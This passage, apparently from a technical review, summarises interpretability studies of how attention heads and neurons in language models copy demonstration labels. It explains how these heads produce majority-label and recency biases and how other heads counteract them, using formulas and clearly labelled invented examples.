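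These attention heads can copy labels that make no sense as answers. Liu labelled descriptions of animals with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog", the right answer.

### Twelve heads for "foo" and "bar"

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) identified individual copying heads and used them to explain both majority label bias and recency bias. They studied Llama-7B and GPT-J on five datasets of reviews, news, financial sentences and hate speech. They replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar" so the models could learn what each label meant only from the demonstrations. Each prompt had two demonstrations of each label.

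They ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell when they set a head's weights to zero, and separately by how much the head's output directly raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, twelve heads were in the top ten on both rankings, six for "foo" and six for "bar". Zeroing these heads had a large effect on accuracy averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | Correct label | Accuracy, all heads | "Foo" heads zeroed | "Bar" heads zeroed |
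|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B | "foo" | 86.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | "bar" | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | "foo" | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | "bar" | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou summarise this as a fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% after intervening in 1% of heads. The 24.4% is the average of the four cases in which they zeroed the six heads for the correct label. In the other four cases, accuracy rose to about 99%. Zeroing Llama-7B's "foo" heads leaves an average accuracy of 49.6% across both correct labels, which is what a model that always answered "bar" would score. The experiment therefore shows that a few heads determine which of the two words the model outputs, but 24.4% exaggerates how much ability the model loses.

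The design is also weak because the last two demonstrations always had the correct label, so a model that only repeated the last label would have scored 100%. The original accuracy of 87.6% reflects both recency bias and real comparison of the texts.

### What the heads attend to and what they write

Yu and Ananiadou propose that the query and key matrices in these heads, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, measure how similar the query is to each demonstration, while the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, extract the label. For example, they gave GPT-2 large the prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:" and converted one head's vectors into words. The key vector at the label after "love" gave "kisses", "love" and "happiness", and the key vector at the label after "two" gave "three", "twelve" and "sixteen". The head's output vectors from these positions gave variants of "bar" and "foo".

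Their averages for the two larger models show a less clear pattern. The table covers prompts on which "foo" was correct. In the last two columns, a positive number means what the head writes from that position, before weighting by attention, favours "foo", and a negative number means it favours "bar".

| Heads | Attention to "foo" positions | Attention to "bar" positions | Preference written from "foo" | Preference written from "bar" |
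|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-7B, "foo" heads | 0.74 | 0.05 | +0.61 | −0.57 |
| Llama-7B, "bar" heads | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.66 |
| GPT-J, "foo" heads | 0.54 | 0.04 | +0.96 | +0.10 |
| GPT-J, "bar" heads | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −1.66 |

Copying requires a head to write both labels about equally well, and only Llama-7B's "foo" heads do. GPT-J's "bar" heads favour "bar" even when they read from a "foo" position, so part of their output is a bias toward "bar" that doesn't depend on the label they read.

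When the researchers swapped the labels, making "bar" correct, the attention weights changed in the expected direction, while the preferences written from each position showed no matching trend. They conclude that attention is the main cause of the change in answer. In Llama-7B's "foo" heads, attention to "foo" positions fell by 21.8%, to about 0.58, and attention to "bar" positions rose by 124.8%, to about 0.11. These heads still attend mostly to "foo" when "bar" is correct, and the model gets such prompts right because the "bar" heads outweigh them. Copying heads can thus have label preferences of their own, in addition to any bias from the demonstrations.

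### Why frequent labels get more attention

Yu and Ananiadou's explanation of majority label bias follows from the way a head distributes its attention. Suppose that a prompt has three "foo" demonstrations and one "bar" demonstration, and that a head attends only to their four labels. If $s_i$ is the match between the query and demonstration $i$, the softmax function gives its label the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

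If all four examples match the query equally well, each label gets a weight of 0.25, so the "foo" labels get 0.75 in total and "bar" gets 0.25. If a weight of 1 on a label adds 1 nat for it, the head adds a net 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 nats for "foo" over "bar", even though the query is no more like the "foo" texts than the "bar" text.

Now let the query resemble the "bar" text a little more, so that its match is higher by $d$. The total weight on "bar" becomes

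$$\alpha_{\text{bar}} = \frac{e^{d}}{3 + e^{d}}.$$

With $d = 0.7$, the weight on "bar" is 0.40, so the head still favours "foo". In a prompt with two demonstrations of each label, the same difference would give "bar" a weight of 0.67. To match the weight on three "foo" labels, "bar" needs $d = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Label counts can explain only a limited amount of bias, though, because a head's weights always sum to one, so its push towards "foo" cannot exceed 1 nat however many "foo" demonstrations the prompt contains.

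To check their explanation, Yu and Ananiadou removed one of the two "foo" demonstrations. Attention to "foo" positions fell in the "foo" heads, and attention to "bar" positions rose in the "bar" heads. This result fits their explanation, but the softmax nearly guarantees it, because the removed label's weight must go to other positions. Their correction is a better test because it changes the attention and measures the resulting answers.

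For this test, they built balanced prompts with two to four demonstrations of each label in random order, then removed one "foo" or one "bar" demonstration. "Foo" was always the correct answer. They multiplied the twelve heads' output from the positions of the rarer label by 0.03 times the ratio of the two label counts, and added the result to the final residual stream. With three demonstrations of one label and two of the other, for example, the factor is 0.045.

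They compared accuracy on each unbalanced prompt set with accuracy on the balanced set, and added the two differences. Averaged over the datasets, the correction reduced this sum from 14 to 10 percentage points in Llama-7B and from 5 to 4 in GPT-J. They calculate the relative reductions as 29.1% and 14.9%, which average to the reported 22%. On the financial sentences, the correction made GPT-J slightly more sensitive to the missing demonstration. More attention to the rare label therefore reduces majority label bias, as their account predicts, but most of the bias remains.

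### Their account of recency bias

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the position information that models use to compute attention. They suggest that in the early layers, the last position takes in more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones, so its representation of the query is already biased towards the class of the nearby ones. They also suggest that in the later layers, position information increases the attention that the copying heads give to the nearest labels.

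The paper tested this by moving the two "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning. Attention to "foo" positions fell and attention to "bar" positions rose. Removing the effect of position inside the twelve heads reduced attention to nearby labels and increased attention to distant ones. A difference between the two orders remained, which the paper attributes to the early layers.

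To correct for the position effect, they recalculated the outputs of these heads without it, on prompts with four different orders of the demonstrations. The standard deviation of accuracy across the orders fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J, which average to the reported 17%. The standard deviation of the attention weights fell by much more, 40.1% and 37.7%, so evening out the attention of these heads has only a limited effect on the answers.

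Accuracy still depends heavily on the order of the examples. Averaged over the datasets, its standard deviation fell from 31 to 24 percentage points in Llama-7B and from 38 to 34 in GPT-J. The position effect inside twelve heads contributes to recency bias in these prompts, but is clearly not the main cause.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

Copying is most harmful when the labels in the prompt are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models demonstrations in which every class had another class's label, so that every sport might be labelled "animal" and every animal "vegetable". With 40 such demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy across 14 datasets was 28 percentage points lower than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations had assigned, so these errors came from copying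 rather than random confusion.

To find the heads responsible, they scored each head by how much more it attends to labels of the query's own class than to other labels. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention from the last position to the label of demonstration $i$, $c_i$ the true class of that demonstration's text, $c$ the class of the query and $K$ the number of classes, the score is

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i=c}\alpha_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i\neq c}\alpha_i.$$

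A head that attends to all labels equally scores zero on a balanced prompt, so the score selects heads that match by meaning. The score was calculated only on a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals, and the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads were selected. On that task, these five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. The same difference was −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

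Setting the outputs of these five "false induction heads" to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The gap shrank by 15.1% when half of the labels were wrong and by 31.5% when the labels were random. Removing five random heads barely helped with wrong demonstrations. The transfer from a toy task to 14 real ones is good evidence that these heads have a general function.

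These results concern copying errors more than label bias, because Halawi and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy, which already corrects for a constant preference for one label. The heads are called "false" only because the labels in these experiments were false. Learning from demonstrations requires the same copying, since a user who deliberately changed the meanings of the labels would want the model to follow the new meanings.

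Attention heads contribute more than MLPs to copying wrong labels, at least in some models. Zeroing all attention heads after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs in the same layers raised it only to 38.0%. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads did not help (45.2% before and 44.4% after). Liu's experiments with identical wrong labels are consistent with the GPT-J result. In Pythia-1B, inserting attention outputs at three layers from a matched run with correct labels restored 98.4% of the lost probability, but inserting the MLP's output at layer 7 restored only 6%.

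### Function vector heads

Function vector heads may matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in general. An induction head copies a particular token, while function vector heads influence what kind of answer the model produces. Researchers average the outputs of function vector heads over many prompts for the same task to obtain a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful demonstrations.

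Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction as Olsson and colleagues had, on repeated random tokens. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for that task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on the two measures did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Still, function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so the two scores were correlated.

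This correlation had misled earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random ones in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation for the main tests and found the same pattern with zero ablation.

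In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores, but no induction head started out with a high function vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt did not measure label bias, so it is unclear how far their results apply to it. Many of their tasks, such as translating a word or naming its opposite, have a different answer for each input. Copying an answer from the demonstrations would usually be wrong in these tasks, so induction heads would help little. Their induction score also detects exact repetition, whereas the heads described by Yu and Ananiadou and by Halawi and colleagues match by meaning. Such a head could have a low induction score and even count as a function vector head. The results rule out literal induction as the main source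 of few-shot accuracy in larger models, but they do not rule out copying from label positions.

### Labels that do not appear in the prompt

Even a perfect copying head cannot supply a label that no demonstration has. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, used this limit to separate copying from other mechanisms. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B answered 73.4% of queries correctly when the right label appeared in the demonstrations and 14.5% when it did not. They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the model's top choice from its entire vocabulary, so random guessing would score close to zero. Copying seems to account for most of the correct answers, but something else produces the 14.5%.

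They traced much of this remainder to "denoising heads", which attend mainly to the query and strengthen the part of its representation that matters for the task. These heads rarely overlapped with induction heads. When the right label was missing, setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 14.5% to 1.1%, while doing the same to random heads reduced it to 10.7%. When the label was present, zeroing the denoising heads reduced accuracy proportionally less, from 73.4% to 56.5%.

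How well a model can produce a label missing from the prompt depends on the other labels in the prompt. Liu used four animal names as labels and left "dog" out of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations included the other three names, Llama-3.2-1B classified 44% of the dog descriptions correctly, Qwen3-8B 46%, and Pythia-1B only 1%. When all eight demonstrations had the same wrong name, all three models scored zero. Varied labels presumably help a model recognise the task as naming animals, which copying alone cannot do.

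### What removing copying heads would do

Removing copying heads does much more harm when the labels are unfamiliar. With familiar labels such as "positive", a model can use what it learned in training, which is probably why GPT-J lost so little accuracy on correct demonstrations without its five false induction heads. It can't do this with "foo" and "bar". Zeroing six heads in Llama-7B made it give the same answer to almost every query, which replaced a moderate bias with an extreme one.

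Removing only a few heads may also fail to reduce the bias, because other heads copy labels too. Liu suggests that this is why zeroing the strongest label-promoting heads in Pythia-1B did not help. If about ninety heads in a model copy labels, the five or six with the highest scores are a small part of the mechanism.

Heads that read the demonstrations' labels are also used across many tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified the top 3% of such heads on each of seven datasets, along with the heads that mainly read the query. The label-reading heads overlapped more across datasets than the query-reading heads did. A head masked to reduce bias in classifying film reviews is therefore likely to be one the model also uses to classify news stories, where its copying may help.

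Adjusting the attention inside a head avoids some of these drawbacks because the head can still compare the query with the demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou's corrections have this advantage over zeroing, although they removed less than a third of each bias in both models.

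## Why the last label is favoured, and the heads that write against it

Correcting the position effect in Yu and Ananiadou's twelve copying heads removed only a small part of recency bias. Studies of other models have found a head that attends mostly to the last label and a larger group of heads that write against that label. The recency bias in a model's answers is therefore what remains after opposing heads partly cancel each other.

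### A head that attends to the last demonstration

Zhou and colleagues compared two attention heads in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B on film reviews from SST-2. Each prompt had one positive and one negative demonstration, and they tested 40 queries, half of them positive. They measured each head's attention to each demonstration's label.

Head 29 attended much more to the last label, whether the query was positive or negative. Reversing the order of the demonstrations moved its attention to the other label, which now came last, so the head was following position rather than preferring one of the two words. Because the head's output favoured the label it attended to, its attention pattern is enough to produce recency bias.

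Head 19 attended about equally to both labels on average, but it attended more to the correct one on 35 of the 40 queries. If all 1,024 heads favoured labels at random, the chance that at least one would do this well would be below one in a thousand.

The design is small, and with only two demonstrations it can't distinguish a special preference for the last label from a gradual increase in attention along the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also chose head 29 with UniBias, their proposed method, which selects heads whose output consistently favours one label, so its biased output is expected. The attention pattern is more informative because UniBias does not use attention weights. Zhou and colleagues later masked head 29 together with seven other heads, but not alone, so its share of the model's recency bias is unknown.

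### Why later positions attract attention

Some models have attention mechanisms that favour recent text by design. ALiBi, a method of representing position, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to how far back the position is. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that any term of this kind moves attention towards the end of the prompt.

Let $s_j$ be a head's score for position $j$ without the position term, and let $b_j$ be a position term that never decreases towards the end of the prompt. If the attention weights $\alpha_j$ are proportional to $e^{s_j + \theta b_j}$, then $\theta$ sets the strength of the position term, and the total weight on the first $k$ positions changes with it as follows:

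$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j = \operatorname{Cov}_{\alpha}\!\left(\mathbb{1}[j\le k],\, b_j\right) \le 0.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[j\le k]$ is 1 for the first $k$ positions and 0 afterwards, so it never increases along the prompt, while $b_j$ never decreases. Their covariance therefore cannot be positive, which means that for any $k$, strengthening the position term never increases the total attention on the first $k$ positions. The paper extends this one-layer result to multiple layers, under an added assumption about how attention changes from one position to the next.

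Llama and Qwen models use rotary encodings instead. These rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the effect of distance depends on the contents of both vectors. The proof does not directly cover rotary encodings, so researchers have to measure whether a given head favours recent labels.

### Preferring the next item and preferring the last

An induction head copies the item that follows a match. In the film prompt it matches every label equally well, so the mechanism itself does not favour the last one. Head 29 could in principle still be an induction head, since it also copies labels.

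Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used lists of random words to separate the two preferences in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. A model that prefers the next item should continue with the word that followed the first occurrence, while a model with a recency bias should favour words from the end of the list. They averaged the probabilities over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words.

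They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 favoured the next item in both versions. Mistral did so after instruction tuning, while Llama-3.1 hardly favoured it. Llama, Mistral and Gemma also slightly preferred words near the end of the list.

Ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced the preference for the next item, though not equally in every model. In base Gemma, the probability of the next word fell from 7.1% to 0.2%. In instruction-tuned Mistral, it was still 1.4%, about a third of its value after ablating a single head. The recency effect did not fall with this preference, and in many cases it grew. This is good evidence that induction heads, as a group, are not the source of recency bias.

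Ablating 100 random heads also tended to strengthen the recency effect. Some of those heads may have been suppressing it, or a damaged model may rely more on nearby text. Bajaj and colleagues do not settle what causes the effect.

In a second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each list followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama normally followed a letter with the correct next one 98% of the time. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 90%. Removing induction heads to reduce recency bias could therefore damage useful copying and leave the bias in place.

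### Labels as stored keys and values

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives the most complete account of how a model reads its demonstrations and of what opposes the last label. Gao and Gao use the term "readers" for the roughly ninety upper-layer heads that copy labels of the query's class. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for Qwen3-4B with arbitrary labels.

Each label position works like an entry in a lookup table. Middle-layer heads write the class of the demonstration's text there, and this class is the key that determines how much a reader head attends to the position. The label is the value that the reader head copies. To test this, Gao and Gao moved the keys or values of eight reader heads from one prompt to the other in matched pairs.

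Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt made the other label correct and lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats. Moving only the eight readers' values lowered it by 2.16 nats, while moving only their keys raised it by 0.56. Replacing the text of one demonstration with a text of the other class, but keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. The keys mattered more in this case, since moving them lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while moving the values raised it by 0.10. Replacing the text with another of the same class had almost no effect.

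If the heads that read the label positions attend more to late ones than to early ones, they can introduce a recency bias into this lookup without changing the stored class or the stored label.

The lookup depends on whether any label has occurred twice. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the readers attend to the first position of the prompt instead. No label repeated in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, which had one positive and one negative demonstration, so the heads they studied may behave differently in longer prompts, although their labels were ordinary words and the strength of this shift in attention varies between models.

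### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao derived a formula for how much attention a reader pays to the labels of the query's class. Suppose that a prompt has $N$ demonstrations and that $n$ of them belong to that class. Let $L$ be the head's attention score for a matching label, measured from its score for a non-matching one, and let $R$ be the combined weight of all other positions before normalisation. The total attention to matching labels is then

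$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + R}.$$

This is the softmax function with the positions grouped by type. $R$ has one term for the first position and another for everything else, but only their sum affects the result. The algebra is true by definition, but whether a head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes is an empirical question.

They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and between two and six classes. The formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of the 140 heads that attended appreciably to labels. Fitting so few conditions is a weak test, so they also used the constants to predict attention in prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07.

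The predictions failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set. More than nine in ten heads attended less to the matching labels than the formula predicted.

The attention patterns explain the failure. Each head divides its attention in nearly fixed proportions. The heads that read most selectively put 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the first position, however many labels there were. Head 11 of layer 29 put 0.18 on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. With fixed constants, that share could have risen to almost 0.25. Adding labels of the right class mostly spreads the same attention over more labels.

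Wu, Guo and Mi observed that order matters less in long prompts. A fixed budget may also help explain this, because each label's share, including the last one's, shrinks as the prompt grows. It is not known why the budgets are fixed, and Gao and Gao say their formula can describe the pattern but not explain it.

### The readers' pull towards recent labels

The reader heads' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. A label at the end of the prompt therefore gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the same label would get at the beginning.

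This pull is large compared with a single reader's preference for labels of the query's class, which is only 0.2 to 0.4 nats. The reader therefore attends more to the last label than to the first, even if only the first belongs to the right class. Its preference can still decide the answer when both classes are spread evenly over the prompt, because the position effects then largely cancel.

For example, suppose that six "foo" demonstrations come before six "bar" demonstrations and that the scores rise evenly by 0.85 nats over the prompt. Each "bar" label comes six places after a "foo" label, so its attention is higher by a factor of

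$$e^{0.85 \times 6/11} \approx 1.59.$$

With the demonstrations grouped by label and "bar" last, an attention head that could not distinguish the classes would put 61% of its label attention on "bar". If the labels alternated and ended in "bar", it would put only 52% there. Grouping therefore makes recency bias much worse without changing how often each label occurs.

This also explains how order can matter a lot for single prompts without changing the average. When Gao and Gao reordered twelve demonstrations, the margin changed by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts. The changes went in both directions because the label that moved to the end was only sometimes correct.

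### Twenty-four heads that push back

Gao and Gao ranked heads by how the margin changed when they replaced each head's output with its average, then tested the top-ranked heads in groups on new prompts. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating another group of 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, raised the margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), nearly tripling it. Ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

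The 24 heads called brakes write against the label that the model has just seen. Without them, the readers make the model prefer whichever label came last. In the intact model, the brakes keep predictions roughly neutral to order with twelve demonstrations, but push them away from the last label with six. The order effect changes sign between the two prompt lengths, which suggests that the brakes overcorrect in the shorter prompts.

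The same ablation raises the margin and exposes a bias. If the last label is correct on half of the prompts, a push against it lowers the margin on those prompts and raises it equally on the others, so the average effect would be zero. The gain of 1.39 nats therefore implies that the brakes also write against the correct answer. The following invented example has both effects.

| Contribution to the margin (nats) | Last label correct | Last label wrong |
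|---|---:|---:|
| Readers, matching the query's class | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Readers, pull towards the last label | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| Brakes, against the correct answer | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Brakes, against the last label | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Margin with brakes | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Margin without brakes | +4.3 | −0.3 |

Removing the heads that write against the last label raises the average margin from 0.6 to 2.0 nats, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50% because the model now always repeats the last label. The average margin can therefore rise even as the classifier becomes less accurate and more biased. The real model might not lose this much accuracy, since the size of its recency bias without these heads varies from prompt to prompt.

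Individual brakes are weak. Ablating the strongest one alone raised the margin by only 0.13 nats, and no head of any kind wrote more than 0.2 nats directly. An experimenter who ablated heads one at a time could easily dismiss each brake and miss their combined effect.

Brakes also oppose the ordinary meaning of the label words. Gao and Gao compared prompts that used natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that exchanged them. Qwen3-4B's margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the words' meaning, the two margins are $R+P$ and $R-P$, so

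$$R = \frac{5.40+0.35}{2} \approx 2.87, \qquad P = \frac{5.40-0.35}{2} \approx 2.52.$$

Removing any one of 54 heads increased $P$, and these single-head effects added up to 3.6 nats. Removing such heads would make the model follow the usual meanings of words more and the demonstrations less. This matters most to a user who has deliberately given a familiar word a new meaning.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

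Heads that write against a copied token were known before the brakes were found. The best understood is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues analysed on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

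They tested this account on the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. For 95.7%, when the model was predicting a token, the head attended most strongly to that same token. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

On ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions and makes it less overconfident. In earlier studies of narrow tasks, the head wrote against the right answer because the token the model was copying happened to be correct. The same could happen in few-shot prediction, where the correct label has nearly always appeared in the prompt already. A head that learned to discourage repetition in web text would then lower the margin even when the model has copied the right label.

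Gao and Gao compare their brakes to copy suppression heads. The comparison fits the part that writes against the correct answer well, but it doesn't fully explain the correction for order. If the brakes reduced everything the readers copied by the same proportion, the margin would shrink but keep its sign. In the example above, a 70% reduction would give margins of +1.29 and −0.09, and the model would still always repeat the last label. To cancel a recency bias, the brakes have to suppress recent labels more strongly than early ones.

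Their attention patterns also partly differ. A copy suppression head attends to the earlier copy of the token it suppresses. When Gao and Gao searched for more heads on prompts with natural labels, most of those they found in the last layers, including the brakes, attended to the first position of the prompt. These heads must get information about the label from the residual stream at the last position, where earlier heads have written it.

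Copy suppression also complicates ablation, because it stops when there is nothing left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated three heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small, and later heads made up for part of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation by suppressing less. If the heads that write against the last label behave in the same way, masking a recency head would also weaken their effect, and the bias would fall by less than the recency head's direct contribution.

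### How suppression develops

McDougall and colleagues suggested that suppressing heads may form to correct crude copying by earlier heads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide evidence that the copying does develop first. They tested Pythia models saved at many points during training on unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John go shopping, and John then hands a drink to someone whose name the model must supply. The right continuation is "Mary", but "John" appears more often and more recently.

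After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the right name on only 31.7% of the prompts, well below chance, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Attention heads that copied the repeated name were already active. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the other name's. The head that later suppresses the repeated name most strongly was still almost inactive and put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. In three Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final weights into the early model and recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement from the rest of training.

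An early Pythia model thus has copying heads but few working heads that counteract them, and it favours the name that is both more frequent and more recent. We can't tell from these prompts whether frequency or recency causes the preference, and the prompts use names in a story rather than labels in a list of demonstrations. Still, the errors are what we would expect from uncorrected majority label bias and recency bias.

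The cause of the brakes' strength in Qwen3-4B is less clear. Gao and Gao expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, since recency bias lowers accuracy on such prompts. They fine-tuned the model for 400 steps on prompts with many demonstrations, and separately on prompts with few. After fine-tuning, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 and 1.44 nats, about the same as before, while the readers became roughly three times as important in both runs.

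### Heads that score below chance

Chang and colleagues may have found the same kind of head in Llama-2-7B by treating each component as a separate classifier. The worst component for SST-2 classified only 12.1% of the reviews correctly on average. Its output contains a lot of information about the query, because reversing its predictions would give 87.9% accuracy.

On prompts with two positive and two negative demonstrations, three of the five worst heads (head 14 in layer 15, head 9 in layer 18 and head 15 in layer 19) attended mainly to the four labels. These three heads attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one on more than 70% of the queries, but their output lowered the score of the label they attended to. For each head, the correlation between its attention to "positive" and the score it gave "positive" was between −0.89 and −0.97.

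This matches the last step of copy suppression, in which a head attends to a label because earlier layers have predicted it. Chang and colleagues did not test whether earlier predictions drive the attention here, so the heads might instead match the query's class themselves and write the result with the wrong sign. The pattern was specific to SST-2. On other tasks, the worst heads usually attended to the start of the prompt, a question mark or a line break. Chang and colleagues also did not ablate the three heads, so it is unknown whether Llama-2-7B would be more accurate or more biased without them.

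### When removing an opposing head helps

Heads that write against the answer are not always useful. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on invented rules. Each prompt had four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, and the model had to infer the rule and label a fifth pair. Wang identified "writers", heads that support the correct label, and "cancellers", heads that suppress it, then ablated each group on new prompts.

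Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the cancellers raised the margin by 0.29 nats, removing the writers lowered it by 0.25, and removing both barely changed it. Ablating two groups together can therefore hide the substantial effect that each has on its own.

These gains do not show that brakes are harmful in general. The models were weak at the task, with accuracy rising from 54.6% to 61.4% in the best case. Replacing the cancellers' output with its average instead of zero changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Some rules also favour one label heavily. One rule depends on whether the two digits are equal, so 56 of the 64 possible pairs have the same label. The most common label in the prompt is then a good guess for the query, and a head that opposes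 it will lower accuracy, even though it might reduce bias on a balanced task.

The same heads can also change roles between tasks. When Wang ablated one group of cancellers on prompts that asked for the opposite of a word, the results showed that the group supported the correct answer. Whether a head opposes the answer depends on both the head and the task, so a list of heads to remove based on one task is unreliable for another.

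### Telling a cause of bias from a correction

Classification tests usually keep the same demonstrations while the query changes, so the last label is the same throughout. If that label is "positive", a head that always writes for the last label adds to "positive" on every query, and a head that always writes against it adds to "negative". Both count as label-biased because each favours one label regardless of the query. However, removing the first head reduces recency bias, while removing the second increases it.

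Neither direct contributions alone nor the average margin can show which of the two heads the model would perform better without, as the invented example illustrated.

A more direct test varies the order of the demonstrations and compares prompts whose last label is correct with prompts whose last label is wrong. With $M$ for the average margin on each set,

$$\text{recency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_{\text{last correct}} - M_{\text{last wrong}}\right).$$

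In the invented example, this is 0 nats with the heads that write against the last label and 2.3 without them. Removing these heads also raises the overall average margin from 0.6 to 2.0, so an experimenter who measured only the average would remove them and miss that their removal makes the model follow the last label.

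## Neurons behind copied wrong answers, and what pruning them does

Zeroing GPT-J's late MLPs barely reduced the copying of wrong labels, but zeroing whole layers can hide the effects of single neurons. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) looked for neurons that promote copying and pruned them by setting their weights to zero. This improved most of their models on most tasks, but it is less certain that the pruned neurons cause the copying.

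### What counts as a copying error

Ali and colleagues call a prediction a copying error if it is wrong and is also one of the labels shown in the prompt. Their main example is a vowel-counting task:

```
Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →
```

The right answer is 3. Answering 2 or 5 would be a copying error, while answering 4 would be an ordinary mistake.

The definition looks only at the answer, so it also counts wrong guesses that happen to match a label in the prompt. Suppose that there are $K$ possible answers and that the prompt shows $d$ different wrong ones. If a model's errors were spread evenly over all wrong answers, the share that counted as copying errors would be

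$$\frac{d}{K-1}.$$

The counts in the vowel-counting task run from 1 to 8, so $K = 8$. The table compares the shares that Ali and colleagues measured in nine models with this chance level, which assumes that all the labels in a prompt differ.

| Demonstrations | Chance level | Range over nine models | Llama-3-8B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14% | 23–99% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 38–78% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 58–81% | 69% |
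| 4 | 57% | 68–91% | 79% |

The evidence for copying is strongest with one demonstration, where the share was at least 75% in eight of the nine models. With four demonstrations, the share was not far above chance. The true chance level is also probably higher than assumed, because most words have two to four vowels, so guesses and labels tend to match even without copying.

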